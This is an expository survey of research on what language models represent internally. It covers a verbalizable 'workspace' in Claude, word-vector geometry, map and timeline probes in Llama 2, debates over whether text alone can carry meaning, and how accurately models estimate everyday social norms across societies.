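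Researchers tested the J-space mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. Editing the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than editing the answer, so the "spider" direction wasn't just an encoding of the answer "8".

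The method finds directions by their effect on words, so they will inevitably have some connection with what the model says. For a fairer test, the experimenters obtained vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the method. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with only 28% for swapping the rest. That 28% fell to 6% when they also held the J-space part fixed.

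Many of these concepts are shared across languages. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness, along with separate features that determined the language of the answer. The newer experiment asked for the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese. The directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers, and replacing them with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The model evidently used the concept before putting it into Chinese. These few examples concern common words with close equivalents in all the languages, so they don't show how much of a model's vocabulary works this way.

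### What runs without these concepts

In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's J-space as it processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model still had the information about the passage's language and used it for writing by a route outside the J-space.

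Line breaking works the same way. While the model wrapped text at the right width, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and an edit that would turn counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not change where it broke lines. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65.

The experimenters also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Scores for judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. On mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy if it could write out its steps.

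Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, is only partly right to list recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Recognizing the right fact among several options apparently depends less on the J-space than producing it without options.

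The name "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialized processes and a shared channel that makes selected information available to all of them. Two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, assess the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They see close parallels in how the J-space supplies the same information to many tasks and is not involved in routine processing. In one experiment, exchanging "France" for "China" once changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

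They also note that the theory predicts the brain has dedicated neurons with long connections for this purpose, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model encodes, as expected from superposition. Brain circuits can also keep information active by sending it round in loops, but a transformer has no such loops within a single pass.

A capacity of 25 concepts seemed high to Dehaene and Naccache, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. They suspected that many of the active directions represented the same idea, and later tests supported this. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, counting all layers together, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, dozens of animal names were active, including some the model had not read yet, so it was probably representing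 the category rather than remembering each word.

Dehaene and Naccache had also asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once. To find out, the experimenters replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed.

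Most of these tests used a post-trained model, but Anthropic also found a J-space in the pretrained model, where it mostly contained what was needed to predict the upcoming text. Post-training added the assistant's own reactions, such as "dangerous" when a user mentioned taking a harmful dose of medicine. In the pretrained model, such reactions appeared only once the model began to write the reply.

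## What patterns of word use carry, and whether they amount to meaning

A base model receives only text, so if its activations arrange the weekdays in a circle, that arrangement must come from how people use the words. Long before anyone could test the idea on a computer, linguists argued that use largely determines meaning. Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) held that the value of a sign lies in its contrasts with the other signs of the language. French "mouton" can mean the animal or its meat, but English "sheep" has a narrower value because "mutton" is the word for the meat.

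Zellig Harris's *Distributional Structure* (1954) proposed that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution, which can be counted. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not. The best-known version of this distributional hypothesis is J. R. Firth's from 1957, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models*, 2026). An obvious weakness is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in much the same surroundings.

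### From word counts to word vectors

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.001 and another 0.002. If they occurred independently, they would appear together with probability 0.000002. If the actual probability is 0.00002, the ratio is 10, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 3.3 bits. PMI is zero for words that occur independently and negative for words that appear together less often than they would by chance.

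A table of PMI for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, and each row is a record of one word's company. Word vectors compress this table. Each word gets a few hundred numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two words' vectors comes close to their entry in the table, which mathematicians call factoring it. Word2vec, a popular program from 2013, never builds the table. It reads through a text and adjusts its vectors to tell real pairs of neighboring words from random pairs. But Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that with enough dimensions one version of this training has its optimum where

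w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here w is the vector of a word, c is the vector of a word near it, and k is the number of random pairs for each real one. The program factors the PMI table, shifted by a constant, without computing that table.

This helps to explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Suppose that a word's PMI with every possible neighbor is the sum of two parts, one for rank and one for gender. "Throne" is common near royal words, and "he" near male ones. Writing r and o for the royal and ordinary parts, and m and f for the male and female parts, the rows of the table are

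king = r + m, queen = r + f, man = o + m, woman = o + f

so that king − man + woman = (r + m) − (o + m) + (o + f) = r + f, which is the row for "queen". Vectors that compress the rows well roughly preserve the sum. Real words have many other associations that don't split so neatly, which is presumably one reason why such arithmetic often fails.

### Circles from counting

Word counts can also produce curved shapes. Take the four seasons, and suppose that the entry in the table is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce every entry exactly:

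spring (1, 1, 0), summer (1, 0, 1), autumn (1, −1, 0), winter (1, 0, −1)

For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 1, and the dot product of spring and autumn is 1 − 1 = 0. The first number in each vector is the same for all four seasons, and the other two place the seasons on a circle in the order they occur.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general version. Their condition, translation symmetry, is that how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name, such as the number of months from March to June. If the words are evenly spaced around a cycle, with positions x from −1 to 1, their vectors have the form

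(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

For the months of the year, the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on get smaller as the waves get faster. The slowest pair of waves therefore dominates and traces a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. For American states, the strongest components vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them to estimate latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

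They also deleted every entry that paired one month with another. In vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the months still appeared in the right order around the circle (leaving out "May", which has other uses). "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the order of the months can also be recovered from how often they occur near other words. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

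The time of year influences what people write about, so the surface statistics of text carry information about the world, and the vectors recover it. But a circle of months in a language model is weak evidence that the model has worked out anything about the calendar, since counting pairs of words is enough to produce one. Evidence that the model calculates with the circle, as Mistral 7B does with weekdays, is stronger.

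### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether a model's activations encode where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the base versions of Llama 2, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On places held out from training, accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. The score was 0.84 for the year historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

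Some of this information is in the spelling of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from counts of two- to four-letter sequences, without any language model, and reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. The data include names such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which half give the answer away. Garg treats the spelling score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

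(R² − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77

Across the models and the two maps, the probes covered 63% to 77% of it. For New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes scored between 0.22 and 0.36, so these probes don't support the claim that the models have a map of the city.

Barenholtz compared Llama 2 with a stronger alternative, vectors based on what appears near names in text. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name, using a standard set called GloVe. Another uses vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, trained on the words around links to each article and on the articles it is linked with. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, is a further comparison.

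| Source of the prediction | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because they already identify which Springfield is meant, while a language model has to infer this from the name. Yet they involve no processing of the name, and they do about as well as Llama 2 on dates. Llama 2 is clearly more precise on places.

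Much of the probes' accuracy comes from identifying which country a place is in. Guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of about 0.96, higher than the probes reach with any of the models. Within countries, predictions from Llama 2 correlate only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though those from GloVe hardly correlate at all. A model could have a separate feature for each country and no map, and the probe would then learn the countries' locations from its own training data.

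Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by leaving out whole countries when they trained the probe. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself, which is 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position, which they took as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and the probe learns to convert them. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than always guessing the average. With whole periods of history left out, the two language models did a little better than guessing the average (R² of 0.11 and 0.19), and all the other vectors did worse.

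There is also some evidence that language models use the information they represent. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracks release dates. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. They tested only three prompts, but finding similar information in word vectors would not explain why changing the neuron changed the predictions.

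### A grid where the map is known exactly

A toy world shows more clearly how learning to predict can produce a map. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks across a grid. Each token was a move up, down, left or right, and after 20 moves the walker had to be at a fixed endpoint. The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position and the number of moves so far, neither of which appears in the data.

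The transformers reached the lowest possible loss. Right after the attention step, three quantities explained 86% to 99% of the variation in their activations: the average horizontal movement per step, the average vertical movement per step, and the logarithm of the number of steps. These averages arise because attention weights all the moves so far nearly equally, and the vectors for opposite moves point in opposite directions. After the moves right, right, up, the average is two thirds of a step to the right and one third of a step up.

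The researchers also trained networks on walks with two possible endpoints and on walks with obstacles. They compared the networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each network and measures how well the two tables agree. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. After the attention layer, the well-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 across tasks. The feed-forward layer then turned the shared map into predictions for each task, and the similarity dropped.

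Sixty recurrent networks, which update a running state after each move, reached the same loss. Probes could also recover the coordinates from these networks, but the coordinates were mixed with other information instead of represented in a separate stage. So the statistics of the walks determine what information a perfect predictor needs, but the architecture influences how that information is arranged.

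### Do different models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. It argues that this happens because pictures and sentences both depend on the same world, and because the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will suit all of them.

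To test this, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They found each image's nearest neighbors among the other images and its caption's nearest neighbors among the other captions, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the vision models.

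Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Chance similarity in CKA, which compares the overall layout of representations, grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the procedure. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85. Larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but there was little evidence that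 they agree on the overall layout.

That correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the trend can disappear because the correction is applied to a maximum over layers. When they compared models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

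Similarity need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones, so a shared architecture can account for much of the similarity. This is a bigger problem for claims based on CKA between language models than for claims about the overlap between captions and images. Yao and colleagues add that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences don't count.

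The overlap between neighbors is the best-supported part, and it suggests that text alone conveys some of the structure that people take in by sight. It doesn't show whether a model that has this structure knows what any of the words are about.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that patterns of word use do not amount to meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies well enough to cut the cable and take one speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are.

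The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about the world.
2. The text that trains a language model is only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of just one of its two sides.

It follows that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. The argument does not cover models that also learn from images or from the results of running code, as many now do.

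Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the plea about the bear and got useless replies. Today's models answer such questions sensibly. That counts against the octopus story as a forecast, although language models are trained on a great deal of text about bears and the octopus had only overheard two people. It doesn't refute the premises, because Bender and Koller distinguish behaving as if one understood from understanding.

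The work on word counts casts doubt on premise 3. Because the world influences which sentences people write, text can reveal a lot about the world's structure. But it may not reveal how words connect to the world, much as a map without place names shows the shape of a coastline but not which coast it is.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) makes the problem precise with a learner that never sees what an expression stands for, but may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as assertions in computer code often state. If each expression's value stays the same in all contexts, as that of "2 + 3" does, the learner can build representations that correctly tell which expressions are equal. If values can change with context, this may be impossible for any algorithm. For example, "n < 1,000,000" is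 true for every n below a million, so a learner that tries one number after another can't know when it has checked enough to conclude that an expression is always true.

Natural language has many expressions whose values depend on context, such as "she" and "now". But the theorem concerns exact success in the worst case, and a model that falls short of that may still get most sentences right. The possibility result is also limited, since the learner finds out which expressions are equal but not what they stand for. Text reveals more if writers try to be informative and avoid redundancy. Under that assumption, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a perfect model's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which others.

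### Meaning without contact

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, deny premise 1. They hold that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts and is used in reasoning. "Unicorn" has a meaning but refers to nothing, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning though both refer to Venus. Saussure's account of contrasts between signs anticipated this view, but a conceptual role also includes the inferences someone would draw.

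On this account, researchers can't tell whether a model grasps meanings from its training data or architecture alone, and have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. When "spider" is swapped for "ant" inside Claude, its answer changes from eight legs to six. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows the concept being used in an inference. A circle of months in a set of word vectors is weaker evidence, because the circle isn't used in any reasoning.

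Near-symmetrical pairs of words are hard to distinguish by their conceptual roles. If "left" and "right" were swapped in every text, most of the relations between words would stay the same. People tell the two apart partly by pointing. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen deny premise 2. They draw on a tradition in philosophy, associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which a word refers partly because of its history. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he learned it from a community that included people who could tell them apart. Similarly, someone who has only overheard the name "Peano" can ask who Peano was, and the question is about the mathematician.

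The text that trains a model also has such a history. People wrote its words to talk about things like elms and Peano, unlike marks left by ants in the sand that happen to look like words. A model's words may therefore refer to the same things as the words of the people who wrote its training data. It is harder to establish whether the model belongs to their speech community in the right way. If belonging requires an intention to use words as others do, someone would have to show that a model has that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled this.

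The two replies make different evidence relevant. If meaning is conceptual role, errors in a model's internal map are evidence about how well it understands place names. If reference comes from a speech community, Llama 2 could refer to a town even while placing it 758 kilometers from its true location, just as people can talk about Ouagadougou without being able to find it on a map.

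## Social norms and everyday expectations as things to predict

Reference books list where towns are and when famous people died, but not most of what people expect of one another, such as how close to stand in a queue or when not to laugh. If a model learns these expectations from text, it has to learn them mainly from how people write about other things.

### Knowing a custom and following it

Suppose a guest enters a home where people take off their shoes at the door. A model might know what people do there, know what they approve of, or follow the custom itself. Each would affect its probabilities differently:

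- If the model knows what people do, it gives "shoes" a high probability after "Before stepping onto the carpet, Maria took off her".
- If it knows what people approve of, it makes "annoyed" more likely than "pleased" after "Tom crossed the carpet in his boots, and his host looked".
- If it follows the custom, it gives a high probability to taking off the shoes when its own output decides what the guest does, for instance when it plays the guest in a text game and nobody has mentioned shoes.

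Any of these can occur without the others. In a story about a rude guest, a good predictor expects the guest to keep his boots on and the host to mind, but this does not show how the model would behave as a guest. Many drivers break speed limits that they approve of. *Whose Norms?* makes a similar distinction in a survey of people in five countries, who were asked what they would do themselves and, separately, what most people would consider appropriate.

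A base model continues the text of polite and rude characters alike, so the question of whether a model acts on a norm applies mainly to post-trained models, which usually write as one character, the assistant.

### Why norms help with prediction

Learning social norms helps a model predict text, because so much conversation depends on expectations that nobody states. Suppose a story continues, "The host glanced at Tom's boots. 'Sorry,' said Tom, and he". A model that has learned the custom of removing shoes indoors might give "bent" a probability of 0.3, and one that hasn't might give it 0.01. If "bent" comes next, the losses are 1.7 and 6.6 bits, so learning the custom reduces the loss on that word by almost 5 bits.

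Reproaches and apologies make sense only if someone has broken a rule. Jokes often depend on a broken rule too. A man who takes off his shoes before getting into an elevator is funny because nobody does that. The same few expectations help a model predict a huge number of texts, which should make them easier to learn than a fact that matters in only one story.

### What people leave out and what they exaggerate

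People seldom write down what everyone already knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats Gordon and Van Durme's example that motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news reports mention plane crashes far more often.

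Researchers have studied reporting bias mostly through the colors of objects. A writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow, but may well mention that it is green. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, note that smaller models such as GPT-2 exaggerated this bias. They asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colors of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Size may not be enough to overcome every kind, since *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that larger models and more data did not by themselves fix the reasoning failures it attributes to reporting bias, though it studied models trained on images with captions.

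Reporting bias should harm a model's knowledge of what people do more than its knowledge of what they approve of. Few stories mention that a guest took off her shoes as usual, but if a guest keeps hers on, someone may complain and state the rule in doing so. Norms that people break without anyone commenting would be the hardest to learn.

Fiction and arguments add a different distortion. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the internet describes unlikely events too often and has countless pages about imaginary worlds. A good predictor can avoid this distortion by learning that guests behave differently in farces and in travel guides. But it then has to identify the kind of text it is processing, and a question without context may not make clear which kind applies.

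A model can also complete familiar phrases without having learned the norm behind them. "Please take off your" is usually followed by "shoes" or "coat", and a model could learn that from counts of word sequences. Tests for the norm therefore need unfamiliar combinations of words, or pairs of sentences in which relying on familiar words gives the wrong answer.

### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

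The simplest expectations concern who does what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models gave to sentences with the same words in a different order. All five, from BERT to the larger MPT, had been trained only to predict words, two of them (BERT and one other) by filling in blanks.

The models were better at telling possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones. Swapping the nouns in "The teacher bought the laptop" makes the event impossible. On 128 pairs like this, the models scored the sensible version higher 93% to 98% of the time, and people always preferred it. The models did worse on 129 pairs where the swap only makes the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy." They scored the likelier version higher 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people.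 Reporting bias may explain some of this gap, since people tend to write about unusual events. The models' scores also depended heavily on the individual words, so a sentence that scored high tended to still score high after its nouns were swapped.

In both kinds of pair, the sensible version describes something typical. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by comparing sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake". The second version is impossible, but "brake" fits the topic of cars. None of the 35 base models tested did better than chance on such pairs, and on average they preferred the impossible sentence more than half the time. The same happened in Mandarin. Pythia models of every size tested, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, never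 rose above chance at any point in training.

This shows that a model's probabilities can follow the topic more closely than the event. It doesn't show that the model has no information about which event is possible. Lepori and colleagues looked for that information in the activations, as follows:

1. They took matched sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday".
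2. They recorded the activations at the final period of each sentence.
3. For each two categories, they averaged the differences between matched sentences to get a direction.
4. They used these directions to classify sentences from other collections, including the one with the explorer and the brake.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities at separating every two categories compared, including on the misleading pairs. Smaller models did much worse. The models tested were openly available, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last to appear during training, and young children also find it difficult. Lepori and colleagues give only preliminary evidence that changing the activations along these directions changes what a model writes, so it is less certain that models use this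 information than that they have it.

Asking a model directly also gives different results. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested base and post-trained versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. On pairs like the one with the nanny, the base version of Mistral chose correctly 82% of the time by sentence probability but only 63% when asked which sentence was more plausible. The post-trained version scored 73% by probability and 84% when asked. Both versions of the other two models answered at chance, though their probabilities were informative.

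Recent assistants still have trouble with borderline cases. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models sort events into four grades of plausibility. In one example, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. The best model correctly classified only 57% of the events meant to be somewhat implausible, such as the hockey player's catch. People also disagreed most about events near the boundary, so some of these errors may reflect unclear categories.

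### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of what people approve of, rather than what is likely to happen. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or taking a selfie in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario five times.

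Its estimates explained 89% of the variation between scenarios and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the group averages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly less accurate by this measure, but more accurate than at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison favors the models, because participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated an average. Someone who knows what most people think, but disagrees, would score badly. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

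Many of the scenarios, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, are unlikely to appear in any text, so the models can't have relied on remembered sentences alone. But they might have used a shortcut. Some behaviors are more acceptable than others everywhere, and some situations are stricter than others, so adding a rating for the behavior to one for the situation would often give a reasonable estimate.

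Several of the largest errors occur where that shortcut fails. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, but people rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. They rated kissing at the movies too high, which Strimling and colleagues suggest may come from romantic scenes in books and films. These explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, but the last is what we would expect if fiction distorts what a model learns about ordinary life.

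The models tended to make the same mistakes, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. In the follow-up, averaging several people's estimates greatly improved accuracy because their errors differed, but averaging several models' estimates helped little. The best estimates combined people and models.

Strimling and colleagues conclude that learning from language alone can produce a sophisticated model of social norms. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they tested only deployed assistants, which may also have learned something about what people find appropriate from training on people's preferences. Running the same test on base models would show how much of this knowledge comes from predicting text.

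### Ninety societies

A model that predicts American averages well may know little about how other societies differ. In the best recent test, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four assistants to estimate the average rating that people in each of 90 societies gave each of 150 scenarios. The actual ratings came from 25,422 people surveyed for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025).

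One can score the answers within a society, by how well a model predicts which scenarios people find more acceptable, or across societies, by how well it predicts where people find a given scenario more acceptable. The table gives the average correlation with the survey for each, where 1 is perfect. The last column compares the spread of the model's estimates across societies with the true spread.

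| Model | Within a society | Across societies | Estimated spread / true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models predict what is acceptable in general much better than they predict who disagrees, and their ratings differ between societies less than half as much as people's ratings do. Random error in the survey explains little of this. Within each society, the models' ratings are more spread out than people's were, so the models aren't simply avoiding extreme numbers.

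Accuracy across societies also depended on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviors that people often called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because writers discuss cultural differences over such behavior more openly. Reporting bias would produce the same pattern, since travelers write about where couples may kiss in public but rarely about where people may read a newspaper. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviors.

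The models' knowledge of past norms was weaker still. The experimenters also asked them to estimate the ratings people would have given twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated changes with an older survey of 26 of the societies. When the experimenters left out listening to music on headphones, three of the four models did little better than chance at identifying which scenarios had become more acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better.

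These results are also a reason for caution about tests of moral attitudes. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) combines two international surveys into 1,357 pairs of a country and a moral issue. A model that had learned only which issues most people condemn could score well when all the pairs are pooled, just as the four assistants do well within each society.

### Whose norms a model reproduces

When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, all four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for an English-speaking country. For three models this was the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, with the United States second. But the ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

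It is unclear whether the models are biased toward wealthy societies. All four had smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the UN's Human Development Index. Most of this correlation disappeared when the analysis controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. The models may therefore do better on wealthy societies because the norms there are easier to estimate, rather than because they contain more information about those societies. The survey is also limited because about 70% of respondents were students, though results for students alone were almost the same.

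Asking in the local language raised the correlations across societies slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. It also made the answers differ more between societies, but the added differences did not consistently match the real ones. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered how their norms differ, whether asked in English or Arabic. Language can also change the values a model expresses when no country is specified. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire about moral values in several languages. Concern about harm scored high in most languages, but scores for the other values varied considerably.

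Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack information about other societies or have it and fail to use it in their answers. The tests of event plausibility showed that a model can have information that its answers don't reflect, so determining which explanation is right would take evidence from inside the models.

A national average also hides disagreement within the country. Participants in *Whose Norms?* agreed less about situations in their own country than about those elsewhere, perhaps because people notice more variety in a culture they know well. A model that gives nearly the same estimate every time can reproduce the average but not the disagreement. Its answers describe a typical member of a society, but few real members may resemble that description.

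### Records of culture or something closer to an agent

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, a model that predicts how Americans rate a selfie in church gives access to many people's judgments in reorganized form, much as a market price summarizes what buyers and sellers know. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

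The comparison of language models to a library that reorganizes written records fits much of the evidence on norms. The models predict average ratings very well, make similar errors to one another, and do worst where the written record is probably thin. But a library could not rate how appropriate it is to do a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview if no book mentioned it, whereas the models generalize from the records to new cases. The comparison therefore works only if "reorganizing" includes a good deal of inference.

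In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people also act by completing patterns, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They model people as actors with a pretrained system much like a language model. If they are right, a guest who takes off her shoes and a model that predicts she will are doing something similar, and completing patterns is no reason to deny that a model could be an agent.

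The theory doesn't show that current models are agents. A guest who keeps her boots on has to deal with her host's reaction, but when a base model predicts the wrong word, training only adjusts its parameters. Post-training narrows this difference by rewarding a model for what it does as an assistant. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a bureaucracy also follows rules and responds to incentives without being a person.

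The tests of events and ratings measure what models know about other people's behavior and approval, so they can't show which of these views is right. A more relevant test would put a model in situations where it has to act, leave the norm unstated, and check whether the model follows it when that makes its task harder.

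## How emotions and cultural knowledge are encoded inside models

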